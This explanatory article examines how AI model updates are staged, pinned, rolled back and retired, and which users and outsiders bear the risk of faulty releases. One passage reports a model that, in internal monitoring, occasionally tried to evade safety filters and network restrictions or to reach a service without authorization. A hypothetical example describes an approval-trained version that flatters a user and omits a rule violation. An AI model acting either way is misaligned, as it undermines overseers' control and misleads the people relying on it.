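# Which users bear the risk when AI model updates are rolled out or reverted in stages

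## How a model update reaches users and how it can go wrong

A large language model is a program that writes text by running its input through billions of numbers, called weights, which a company sets by training. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. Many other firms' products send requests to a provider's model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. Providers keep changing these models after launch. Programmers can call ChatGPT's current model by the name "chat-latest", and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists three replacements of the model behind that name between August and November 2026.

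Providers rarely send an update to everyone at once. In a staged rollout, they release it to some users first and then to more in steps, which limits the damage a fault can do before someone stops the rollout. The first users are still exposed to any fault. In July 2026, OpenAI began releasing the model GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT to eligible paid plans, but not to free users, subscribers to the low-cost Go plan or people who had not logged in (OpenAI, 2026). A serious fault in that model would have affected only users on the eligible plans. When a provider tries its updates on free users first, they bear this risk instead.

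### From training to full release

For a typical update, engineers take a base model and train it further, on sample answers and on signals that reward some answers over others, until they have a candidate. The candidate is a new model version, or snapshot: one fixed set of trained weights, usually with a name and a date to identify it. (Anthropic also applies "snapshot" to copies saved partway through training, as in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. For users, the snapshot that matters is the one behind the product.)

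Staff next test the candidate offline, with no user present, by running it on sets of questions and tasks and grading the results. By 2026 OpenAI had added a simulation of deployment, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Engineers take recent conversations, delete the old model's answer, let the candidate write a new one, and count how often it misbehaves to predict how often it will do so after release. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst misses were roughly ten times larger. The method works fairly well for common faults, but it cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service with 100 million messages a day, a fault just under that threshold would still occur nearly 500 times daily.

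OpenAI's rehearsal replayed only conversations from ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data to improve models. If people who refuse that permission use the product differently, the rehearsal is less likely to reveal their problems in advance. It also can't cover conversations that haven't happened yet, which matters when a more capable model leads people to try new things.

Employees are often the first people to use a candidate model for real work. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Opus 5, it found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to reach a service without authorization. Anthropic says these attempts made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. OpenAI now simulates this stage beforehand. It replayed 120,000 of its employees' sessions with coding agents (programs in which a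 model takes actions as well as writing text) to preview how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company.

The update then goes to real users, at first only a few. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists an A/B test as the last check before launch. An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares the results. How much it can reveal depends on its statistical power, the chance that a test of a given size detects a real difference.

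The wider rollout often begins with a canary group, the small share of users or requests that gets an update first so that faults show before it spreads. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for software engineers, gives the example of a faulty release that fails on 20% of the requests it handles. Sending it to 5% of traffic instead of all traffic lowers the overall failure rate from 20% to 1% (0.05 × 0.20).

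The case for staging rests on that calculation, which averages over all users. On average, users see one-twentieth as many errors as they would in a full rollout, but users in the canary group are no better off, since one in five of their requests still fails. Staging therefore reduces the total number of failures but concentrates those that remain in the canary group. It also makes them harder to detect. In Google's example, the errors barely show on a graph of all traffic, and engineers have to plot each version separately to find them.

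The example is also easy because a failing web server returns an error code, which a machine can count. When a chatbot gives bad advice in a fluent paragraph, the monitoring software logs a success. Providers therefore also watch indirect signs, such as thumbs-down clicks, complaints and changes in how much people use the product.

When those signs look bad enough, the provider can order a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version or setting. A rollback also happens in stages. In 2025, OpenAI first reduced a fault with a quick change to the model's instructions, then took about 24 hours to roll back the update.

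### Four things that can change under one name

A provider can change a model's weights, system prompt or reasoning effort, or the software and hardware that serve it, without changing the product name users see. A hypothetical example shows how each change could make the same answer worse.

Marta runs a bakery. Every Friday she gives a chatbot a photograph of next week's staff schedule and asks whether it breaks any working-time rules. This time the schedule has Tom closing the shop at 11 p.m. on Sunday and opening it at 5 a.m. on Monday, but the rules require eleven hours of rest. The chatbot misses the violation, which it would have caught last month.

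Suppose the provider has replaced the model's weights with a new version, trained partly on users' approval. The new version compliments Marta on a well-balanced week and does not mention Tom. This is a behavioral regression, a change that makes a model act worse in some respect than it did before the update. If the new version still scores higher on average, Marta's question is also a sample-level regression, meaning that the old version answered it correctly and the new one gets it wrong.

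The **system prompt** is the provider's standing instructions, which the software places ahead of every conversation. If someone adds a line asking for short answers, the chatbot might list two smaller problems and stop before it gets to Tom. Anthropic made this kind of mistake in April 2026 in Claude Code, its coding agent. A new instruction capped final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more, and a later test found a 3% drop in performance, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The system prompt can also help. With identical weights, Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt.

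The **reasoning effort** setting controls how much computation a model uses to reason before it answers. OpenAI's levels range from "none" to "max", depending on the model, with higher levels favoring quality over speed. Suppose the provider lowers the default to save time, and the chatbot now checks each day separately and never compares Sunday night with Monday morning. Marta could raise the setting if she knew about it, but users tend to keep the default. When Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code in March 2026, most users stayed on the lower level even after the company added notices about how to change it.

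The answers Marta gets depend on the software and hardware around the model as well as on its weights. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers that screen them and the sampling logic that picks each word. A bug could garble her photograph, so that Tom's early shift ends up in the row of the colleague below him. OpenAI had a similar problem in September 2026. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22 and three days later fixed an image-encoding error that had weakened both models' understanding of pictures. The *Changelog* entry advised customers who send images to run their tests again.

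In all four versions of the story, Marta gets a confident answer that leaves out Tom. She cannot tell which cause is at work, and a professional would struggle to tell too. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that a change seen from outside could come from new weights, new safety policies, a change in the serving system, or the randomness with which these models generate text. Because of that randomness, a model may answer the same question differently even when nothing has changed.

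The cause of a fault determines which users it affects. The instruction in Claude Code's prompt did not affect API customers, who did not receive that prompt. The image bug reached the API but could affect only people who sent pictures. A fault in the weights is present wherever that version of the model is deployed.

### Versions, aliases, canaries and betas

Programmers who build on a model write its name into their code. Some names identify a single version, so the programmer chooses when to update. Others look similar but are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version, so an update can arrive without the programmer doing anything or expecting it.

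| Name in the code | What it is | What happens when a newer version comes out |
|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | A version | Nothing; the new release gets a new name |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | An alias | It moves to the latest dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 |
| gemini-flash-latest | An alias | It moves, after two weeks' notice by email |
| chat-latest | An alias | It moves whenever OpenAI updates it |

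The first two rows show how easy the mistake is to make. Anthropic dropped the date from its model names with the 4.6 generation and now has to explain that a dateless name still refers to a fixed version. Google promises its two weeks' notice for "latest" names but tells most customers with live products to use a specific stable model. OpenAI also advises against using chat-latest in live products.

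Pinning is a customer's choice to stay on a named version of a model until the provider retires it. OpenAI offers snapshots for this purpose, so that performance and behavior "remain consistent". The protection is partial, because pinning fixes the model's weights but not the systems that serve it. Anthropic acknowledges that changes to those systems occasionally produce small differences in behavior. Google says only that stable models "usually" do not change. Pinning is also a tool for people who write code. Marta, who uses an app, can choose only from the menu the provider shows her.

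A canary group and an opt-in beta both give a few people an update early, and company announcements can make the two hard to tell apart. People in an opt-in beta have asked for early access and know that the version is unfinished, so they can avoid using it for anything important. People in a canary group usually haven't asked for the update and may not know they are in the group, so they go on relying on the product as before. Google's "experimental" models resemble a beta when a developer picks one by name, since Google releases them to gather feedback and warns that they are typically unsuitable for live products. But a "latest" alias can also point to an experimental release, so a developer who uses the alias may get one without choosing it. Beta volunteers are also seldom typical users, so a fault that would cause trouble for a typical user may never affect them.

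### Who can be hurt

The provider's own staff are the first to use a faulty candidate model, but they know it is a candidate and can usually reach the people who built it. Free users and subscribers of the provider's apps get it next, possibly at different times, and subscribers also have money at stake.

API customers are mostly businesses and developers, and a change that would merely annoy a person in conversation can break their programs. Software that needs answers in a strict format may stop working if the new version adds a friendly sentence at the top. Chishti and colleagues argue that a provider cannot anticipate requirements this specific in its own tests, so customers should test each update before they adopt it. This is sound advice for a firm that has engineers to spare and can pin a version, but it does little for a small firm on an alias.

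Each API customer has its own users. If Marta had used a scheduling app from a software company, she might never have learned that a language model was processing her timetable, whose model it was, or when it changed. The model's provider would have no relationship with her and no obvious way to warn her.

The last group is outsiders, people who never used the model, and no scheme that staggers a release among users protects them. Tom, who works on five hours' sleep because of an answer he never saw, is an outsider. Outsiders can suffer even before an update has any users. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, cites a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models, as a sign of growing risk.

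### Exposure, harm and detection

Evidence about a faulty update can describe who was exposed, who was harmed, or who noticed. The sizes of these groups often differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose a provider with two million users gives a faulty version to 5% of them, or 100,000 people. Perhaps 2,000 ask it something that triggers the fault, 300 act on the wrong answer, and 12 write in to complain. A journalist could truthfully report that the update affected 100,000 people, that it affected 300, or that the company received a dozen complaints.

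The numbers for exposure, harm and noticing also come from different sources. Providers can measure exposure from their own logs if they record which version answered each request. Harm mostly happens where those logs don't reach, such as in a bakery, and may fall on someone outside the exposed group. To notice a problem, users need something to compare the answer with. Marta has this week's answer from the new version but none from the old one, so she has no reason to suspect an error unless she checks the schedule herself.

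Users sometimes notice a faulty update before the developer does. When Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026, three separate changes were affecting different groups of users on different dates, and together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic acknowledges that neither its employees' own use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first, and it credits users' reports with identifying them. Those users write software, check whether it runs, and know where to file a complaint. A similar fault affecting people who ask for advice they cannot check would produce fewer reports for the same amount of harm, and might never be recorded.

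## Who gets an update first under the companies' own rules

Whether a user gets a new model within days of its release or weeks later often depends on their plan and who administers their account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish their rules in release notes and help pages, as does Microsoft, which resells other firms' models through its cloud service, Azure. The table shows the rules as of late 2026. "None described" means the companies' documents don't mention that choice.

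| Group | Default place in the order | Choice to wait | Choice of an older version | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free app users (ChatGPT Free and Go) | After subscribers, on a smaller model | None described | None described | No stated minimum |
| Paying individuals (ChatGPT Plus and Pro) | First, with Pro often ahead of Plus | None described | Older models on the menu, while they last | No stated minimum; about two weeks for GPT-4o |
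| Enterprise and education | With Pro or after it; the strongest models stay off until an administrator acts | Yes, for the administrator | Older models on the menu, sometimes for longer | No stated minimum |
| API customers | All at once, on general release | Yes, by pinning | Yes, until shutdown | OpenAI: 6 months, 3 for specialized models, as little as 2 weeks for previews. Anthropic: 60 days |
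| Azure customers (cloud resale) | Worldwide deployments first, single-region ones last | Yes, until retirement | Yes, until retirement | 60 days, or 30 for previews |

### Subscribers and free users

OpenAI tends to start with its top plans. On July 9, 2026, it launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks. On web and mobile, Pro, Pro Lite, Enterprise and Edu (education) users got it first, and Plus and Business users got it over the following days, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. Free and Go users did not get it. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol first to Pro users, then to Plus, Business, Enterprise and Edu users.

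Pro subscribers are therefore often the first large group to use a new OpenAI model for real work, and any faults that the tests missed reach them first. They can switch to an older model as long as OpenAI keeps one in the menu. The order varies, though. When OpenAI changed how ChatGPT handles long pasted text, Enterprise and Edu customers got the change in August 2026, after every other plan.

Free users wait longer for new models and may then get a different model from paying users. In August 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the GPT-5.6 family, the default for Free and Go users, while Plus and Pro users got a revised GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* described this as restricting free users to the company's weakest model. OpenAI objected that Luna was a step up from the previous free default, GPT-5.5 Instant. In OpenAI's internal evaluation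 on finance, medicine and law, the share of responses with at least one factual error was about 62% lower with Luna and 68% lower with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

Both sides have a point, because they are making different comparisons. Free users got a better model than they had before, but a worse one than subscribers got. On OpenAI's own figures, Luna's answers contained an error about a fifth more often than Sol's (38% of the old rate against 32%). The Decoder reports that free users once had some access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models and now have none. A new "Think" button lets Luna reason for longer but does not switch to a stronger model.

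Under this arrangement, free users get less protection from going last than they might expect. Subscribers had used GPT-5.6 Sol for about a month by then, but Luna is a separate, smaller model, so complaints about Sol would reveal little about faults specific to Luna. API customers had been able to use Luna since July 9, which gives free users some protection. If Marta is on the free plan and Luna can't read her staff schedule but GPT-5.5 Instant could, she has no documented way to return to the older model.

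### Enterprise customers and the right to wait

Large organizations, unlike individual users, have an administrator who can hold back a change. For several features in 2026, OpenAI gave Enterprise workspaces about two weeks in which the feature stayed off unless an administrator turned it on. After that, it turned on automatically unless an administrator had opted out. Improved memory worked this way in June and ChatGPT Work in July. For a new voice system, announced on July 23, workspace owners who wanted it early had to turn on a setting called Early Model Access. By August 7, the new system was the default wherever voice was enabled, regardless of that setting.

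An administrator who did nothing thus got updates about two weeks after the early adopters. That delay protects against a faulty update only if someone finds the fault within those two weeks.

OpenAI applies a stricter rule to its strongest models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, GPT-6 Astra is off by default for Enterprise and Edu, even where Early Model Access was already turned on. The two-week process also does not apply at launch, so Astra stays off until an owner enables it. The previews of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are also off by default.

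The rule is looser for ordinary chat. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 to Enterprise workspaces through the permission they had already set for GPT-6 Sol. There was no new preview period, so administrators who expected the two-week wait they had learned about in July did not get one. Members who had chosen "Latest" in the menu, an alias like "chat-latest" in code, moved to GPT-6, while those who had explicitly chosen GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it.

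Administrators who try to hold back a new model can fail, because a ChatGPT workspace member can use a model if any of their roles allows it, even if other roles forbid it. In September OpenAI added a page where administrators can check which models a given member can use. Since August they have also been able to turn off automatic updates of the ChatGPT desktop app, but then they must distribute security fixes themselves, and OpenAI offers no version pinning, stable channel or extended support for old versions. Turning off app updates doesn't delay changes to the model, which runs on OpenAI's servers.

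Organizations that use Google's office suite, Google Workspace, can get new features earlier on the Rapid Release track or later on the Scheduled Release track. Google's *Choose when users get new features* suggests that large organizations keep their main account on the Scheduled track and set up a second account, under another domain, on the Rapid track, so that staff can try features before the rest of the organization has them. AI features have followed these tracks. In February 2026, Google was rolling out speech translation in its video meetings to Rapid Release domains, with Scheduled Release domains due later that month. When Google resumed a paused rollout on August 21, it again put Rapid Release domains ahead of Scheduled Release ones.

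The tracks usually cover significant changes to the web versions of products such as Gmail, Docs and Meet. Google's list does not include the Gemini app, and features that administrators control typically fall outside the tracks. An unannounced replacement of the model behind an existing writing tool might well reach users on both tracks at the same time. Rollouts are also hard to reconstruct later because Google dates its public table of new features by the Scheduled track and does not show when the first users got them.

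Organizations that want features earlier still can join Gemini Beta, which Google called Gemini Alpha until July 2026. Google's *Gemini Alpha is now Gemini Beta* (2026) states that administrators keep their existing controls and that end users have no setting for the name change. thenote.app's *Google Workspace Updates*, a summary of Google's 2025 announcement, adds that administrators could turn the program on for everyone or for chosen units, and that Google might change or remove features without notice. Because the organization opts in, an employee may be enrolled without having asked, which makes them more like a member of a canary group than "beta" suggests.

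Claude Code gives individuals a similar choice. Its "latest" channel delivers each release at once, while its "stable" channel delivers a version that is typically about a week old and skips releases with major regressions. People on "latest" in effect test the software for people on "stable", so the default matters, and it depends on how someone installs the program. Anthropic's own installer defaults to "latest". Its documented commands for Linux package managers set up "stable", which the company says fits most users.

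Customers can also install a specific numbered version, and companies can require all their staff to use a particular channel or range of versions. These settings control the program on the user's machine and don't change the model's weights. But they can limit access to models, because a new model may need a newer version of Claude Code than the "stable" channel provides.

### Pinning and notice on the API

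On the API, new models generally become available to all customers on the same day, but only code that uses an alias switches to them automatically. By October 2026, OpenAI had pointed the alias "chat-latest" to the model that ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users get. Free users get a different model, so a developer who uses the alias to preview ChatGPT is testing only the subscribers' version.

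The value of pinning a version depends on how much notice customers get before its shutdown. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and at least three for specialized variants and image models, but previews may get as little as two weeks. It reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5, from June 11 to December 11, 2026, but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose shutdown it announced on October 14, 2026, for January 14, 2027. Its list of retirements includes no reason for the shorter period. The company may be able to sell some developers dedicated capacity so that they can keep using a model after its shutdown.

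Anthropic promises less notice. The current *Model deprecations* offers at least 60 days before a model is retired, while an earlier version, *Model Deprecations*, offered at least six months. The dates on the current page show that Anthropic now keeps close to the minimum. Customers had 181 days to leave Claude 2 and 189 to leave Claude Opus 3, both announced in the first half of 2025, but the notice in Anthropic's five announcements of 2026 ran from 60 to 62 days. Short notice isn't new, since Claude 1 customers had only 63 days in 2024. Anthropic does name an earliest possible retirement date for its current models, usually a year after release.

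Sixty days is probably enough for a team with its own tests and someone free to run them. It leaves little time for a small firm that has to find which of its products use the model, rewrite instructions that worked with the old version, and check the results. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own API but tells those on cloud platforms to look up the dates themselves, so the firm may not get a warning.

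People who use the apps lose old models sooner than programmers do. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI said Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use it until April 3 inside custom GPTs, which are tailored versions of ChatGPT. API customers have it until January 2027, eleven months longer than ordinary subscribers. Anthropic seems to follow the same order. The developer Bill Hong wrote in a personal blog post, *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would leave the claude.ai menu on May 15, 2026. According to Anthropic, the API kept that model until November 30.

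### Azure: forced upgrades, region by region

Customers who buy models through Azure set up a "deployment", their own configured connection to a model. How soon they get new models depends on where they choose to have the computing done. Microsoft offers new models first in Global Standard deployments, which may process a request anywhere in the world. Reserved global capacity comes next, then "data zones", which keep processing within a defined area such as the EU, and finally deployments tied to one region.

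Microsoft's *Working with models* describes three upgrade settings for standard Azure deployments. A deployment can move to a new default version within two weeks of Microsoft naming it, move only when its current version retires, or never move, in which case it stops working on the retirement date. If the customer doesn't choose a setting, the deployment moves at retirement. This default favors the customer by delaying the update as long as possible, whereas ChatGPT users who leave their settings alone get the new model early.

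The protection ends on the upgrade date. Microsoft upgrades standard deployments region by region, and may do so even where the new version wasn't previously available. On March 31, 2026, it moved two versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 in eight regions where GPT-5.1 had not been available in that type of deployment. Customers there could try GPT-5.1 beforehand only through another region or type of deployment. To soften this, Microsoft makes replacements available in Global Standard about 90 days before a retirement. It gives at least 60 days' notice by email and grants no extensions.

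Customers who reserve capacity don't get automatic upgrades and must migrate by hand. In the government cloud, Microsoft doesn't upgrade customers if the new version isn't available in their region and deployment type. It also keeps GPT-4.1 available there until October 2027, a year longer than in the commercial cloud.

The order of regions is harder to establish. In 2025 Microsoft said that it published the order for its upgrades. In a copy of a 2026 version of the policy, Microsoft states that no schedule exists for a specific region. Microsoft again promises a published schedule in the current policy, but the retirement schedule it maintained in June 2026 gives one date per model version and does not list regions.

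Buying through a reseller can also lengthen or shorten the time a version stays available. On OpenAI's API, GPT-5 ends in December 2026 and GPT-4.1 in January 2027. On Microsoft's June list, GPT-5 was due to end in February 2027 and GPT-4.1 in October 2026.

Azure customers can let Microsoft's "model router" pick a model for each request. In August 2026, Microsoft added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family to the router's pool and dropped four older models. InfoQ (2026) reported that teams on the default configuration got the new pool automatically, while teams that had named their own subset of models did not. Microsoft's announcement presented the automatic change as the main benefit. That may be true for a team with no time to compare models, but such a team is also the least likely to notice if one of the new models handles its requests badly.

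### Countries and languages

Models tend to reach countries at the same time, but the features built on them often don't. OpenAI made ChatGPT Work available in all supported regions at launch, but on the same day it did not let users in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland or the United Kingdom publicly publish websites built with ChatGPT. A feature that records repeated tasks, released in June 2026, was also unavailable in the EU, the UK and Switzerland. Computer History, which tracks a user's activity across apps, was unavailable in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland on August 13 but had opened to Enterprise users there by August 20.

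OpenAI gives no reason in its notes for any of the three, though privacy and technology law is the obvious guess. Europeans were exposed to any early faults in these features later than Americans were, in one case by a week.

Access to a new model can depend more on where data is processed than on where the user is. GPT-6.1 Terra is unavailable to workspaces that require processing in the United Arab Emirates, and OpenAI specifies that the restriction depends on the processing location, not the user's. Azure customers with strict data rules get new models last for the same reason. In April 2026, SRILAKSHMI C (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer that GPT-5.4 mini and nano were available in American data zones but not yet in the European one. Another forum user, osloman, reported that the newest OpenAI model for processing within eastern Australia was GPT-4o, a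 model from 2024.

Some customers are legally required to keep their data in the country, where only older models are available. Microsoft attributes the delay to capacity, saying that single-region deployments get a new model as older ones retire and free up machines. These customers are well protected from new faults, but they wait longer for everything else that newer models bring, including fixes not made to older ones.

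When Google says who gets an update first, it names languages more often than countries. One AI search feature for Workspace started in English and 28 other languages, the same ones an existing Gemini tool supported. The clearest example of market testing is a live translation beta for headphones, which Android users in the United States, Mexico and India tested before users elsewhere. According to a copy of the announcement in Releasebot's *Gemini Release Notes*, Google planned to adjust the feature based on feedback and bring it to more products in 2026. Google did not explain why it chose those three countries.

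### Selected partners first

Companies have begun giving a few selected users access to their most capable models before everyone else, including their highest-paying subscribers. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on June 26, 2026, thirteen days before its general release on the API on July 9. OpenAI did this at the US government's request and told the government which partners were taking part, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company objected to making this a regular practice, saying it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems.

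Releasing to partners first serves a different purpose from a canary group. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI worried mainly that users might harm others with a model unusually good at finding security flaws. A partner-first release largely protects outsiders, whom ordinary staging leaves exposed.

Partners still bear a burden, since OpenAI warned that its new safeguards might refuse legitimate requests or pause them for review. The preview was partly meant to find such cases. But the partners used GPT-5.6 through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and not in ChatGPT. Their two-week preview could reveal a filter that blocks legitimate security work, but it was unlikely to reveal faults that depend on ChatGPT's own system prompt or on the questions people ask a chatbot about their health or rent. The first subscribers to get the model in July were still the first people exposed to any such faults.

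Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users on October 28, 2026, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published that month by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A list reproduced in Releasebot's *Google Release Notes* shows that by December 3 the model supported a new preview feature of Google's API.

Some models are available only to a selected group. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Rosalind, a biology model, to organizations it has approved for internal research, and it requires separate approval for models it trains specially for security testing. According to endoflife.date, Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 only to approved customers.

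In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. During the pause, ordinary users aren't exposed to faults in Anthropic's new frontier models, but they also go without any improvements those models would bring.

### Gaps in the published rules

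The four companies' rules put groups in order, but none gives the percentage of users in a first step or explains how the company picks them. OpenAI writes that a feature is "rolling out gradually" or that access depends on "rollout status", and Google allows up to 15 days for a change to become visible across an organization's accounts. A Pro subscriber can know that Pro comes before Plus, but can't find out whether they are in the first 1% of Pro users or whether chance, location or heavy use put them there.

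Most of the rules also cover only named models and visible features. No notice period applies when a provider rewrites a system prompt or lowers the default reasoning effort, because neither change retires a model or feature. Changes like these made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026.

A written rule also doesn't show what a company did. Outsiders can see that GPT-4o got three months, against a stated minimum of six, because OpenAI publishes both the rule and the dates. They have no such record for the order of a rollout. Even published dates can conflict. Anthropic states that its retirement dates apply on Microsoft's platform, and it gives November 30, 2026, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and January 22, 2027, for Claude Opus 4.5. Microsoft's June list gave October 19, 2026, for both. Microsoft may have corrected its list since then, but a customer planning a migration in June would have had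 good reason to believe it.

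## What a small first group of users can and cannot reveal

Outsiders who don't know the size of a company's first group can't check whether it was large enough to catch a particular fault, but they can work out how large it needed to be. That size depends heavily on what share of the people harmed report the harm, and on whether it falls evenly on all users.

### When nobody reports a problem

If a canary group shows no harm, that limits how common the harm is likely to be, but it doesn't prove that the update is harmless. Suppose an update harms each user independently with probability p. The chance that it harms none of the n users in the group is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if n users show no harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 users,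 that upper bound is about 1 in 1,000.

A small share of a large chatbot's users can reveal much rarer harms. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience in spring 2025 at 500 million people a week, so a 1% canary group would have had 5 million members. If none of them were harmed, the true rate of harm would very likely be below 1 in 1.7 million.

But a provider learns of only some harms. If a harm affects 1 user in 100,000 in a week, it affects about 50 people in the canary group and would affect about 5,000 at full release. If 1 case in 100 leads to a report that someone at the company recognizes as the sign of a fault, the provider can expect an average of 0.5 such reports from the group. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. Otherwise, the provider sees no sign of the fault and releases the update to everyone. If staff need three matching reports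 before they take a pattern seriously, the chance of getting enough falls to about 1.4%.

The figure of 1 in 100 is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the company recognizes 1 case in 10, the chance of getting a signal from the same group is 99%. If it recognizes 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 5%. The rule of three must also be adjusted for unrecognized cases. If 1 case in 100 is recognized, finding none among 5 million users is compatible with a harm rate of about 1 in 17,000, or 30,000 people at full release. Making reports ten times as likely to get through therefore improves detection as much as making the canary group ten times as large, without exposing more users.

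Developers can also receive reports of a problem and fail to recognize it. In October 2018 Microsoft paused a Windows 10 update that had deleted some users' files. The loss affected 1 in 10,000 installations, according to Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018). At that rate, by the rule of three, 30,000 installations would give a 95% chance of at least one case. Microsoft's volunteer testers had reported lost files months earlier. Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update* cites people familiar with the matter who said engineers read those reports but mistook them for an older, harmless problem. In that older problem, Windows logged people into a temporary account, where their files only seemed to be gone. Fortune (2018), relaying a report by Engadget, said instead that nobody flagged the issue because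 it seemed to affect only a few users.

By either account, testers had reported the problem. Microsoft responded by letting them rate the severity of the problems they report, so that it could pick out the worst ones "even when feedback volume is low".

Providers can also learn more from a test in which nothing went wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each question was to produce a harmful answer, not just whether it did so once. A model that refuses a question 999 times out of 1,000 will usually pass an ordinary test, but people on a busy service may ask similar questions thousands of times.

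The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test set. It then fits a straight line relating those scores to the logarithm of how rare they are, and extends the line to questions too rare to have appeared in the test. When the researchers used 900 questions about dangerous substances to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk, which is accurate enough to be useful for a problem nobody has observed yet. But the forecasts depend on later users asking the same kinds of questions. They also require someone to define the bad answer in advance, and Marta's provider has probably not defined "misses a rest violation in a photographed schedule".

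### Harm that disappears in the average

Providers often look for a change in a rate, such as the share of users who complain, rather than individual alarming reports. This works well when a fault affects everyone slightly but poorly when it affects a few people severely.

Suppose 1% of users complain in a normal week. An update doubles this to 2% among people who send photographs of tables, who make up 1% of users, and changes nothing for anyone else. The overall rate becomes 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 2%, or 1.01%. To tell 1.00% from 1.01%, the provider needs this many users in each arm of the test, with the old version in one arm and the new version in the other:

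n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two complaint rates. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% in a two-sided test, which checks for a change in either direction. The 0.84 sets the statistical power at 80%, so the test would miss a real difference one time in five. The formula gives about 15.6 million users per arm. Comparing a canary group of 5 million with 5 million users on the old version would detect the change only about 35% of the time.

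Suppose the provider instead compares only the people who send photographs of tables. Telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 of them per arm. Since they are one user in a hundred, the provider has to enroll about 230,000 users in each arm to find that many, which is still less than a sixtieth of 15.6 million. The required sample is so much smaller because the formula squares the difference between the rates. Comparing all users shrinks that difference a hundredfold, which raises the required sample roughly ten-thousandfold, while searching for a group that makes up 1% of users raises it only a hundredfold.

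But someone has to know which group to look at. A provider could test a hundred groups separately, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it would get five false alarms on average from a harmless update. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. With a hundred groups, this raises the requirement from 2,300 members per arm to about 5,500, which a large provider can easily meet. The correction can also make it harder to confirm improvements. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports a test of the coding assistant in which programmers dismissed 10.06% fewer suggestions from a new model, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction.

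A provider can't correct for a relevant trait it doesn't record. It can sort users by country, language or plan, but probably not by whether they can check the answers they get.

Some of the groups that matter most are far smaller than 1% of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. A canary group of 5 million would include about 3,500 people from the first group and 7,500 from the second. If an update doubled complaints among the second group, the overall complaint rate would rise from 1% to 1.0015%. Detecting that change would take about 690 million users per arm, more than the whole service has in this example.

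Looking only at that group would take about 1.5 million users per arm, if the company could identify its members. OpenAI warns that identifying them is hard and compares it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If half the flagged users don't belong to the group, a doubling of complaints looks like a rise from 1% to 1.5%, and the experiment needs about 7,700 flagged users per arm instead of 2,300. For this reason, OpenAI supplements live traffic with offline tests on conversations chosen for their difficulty.

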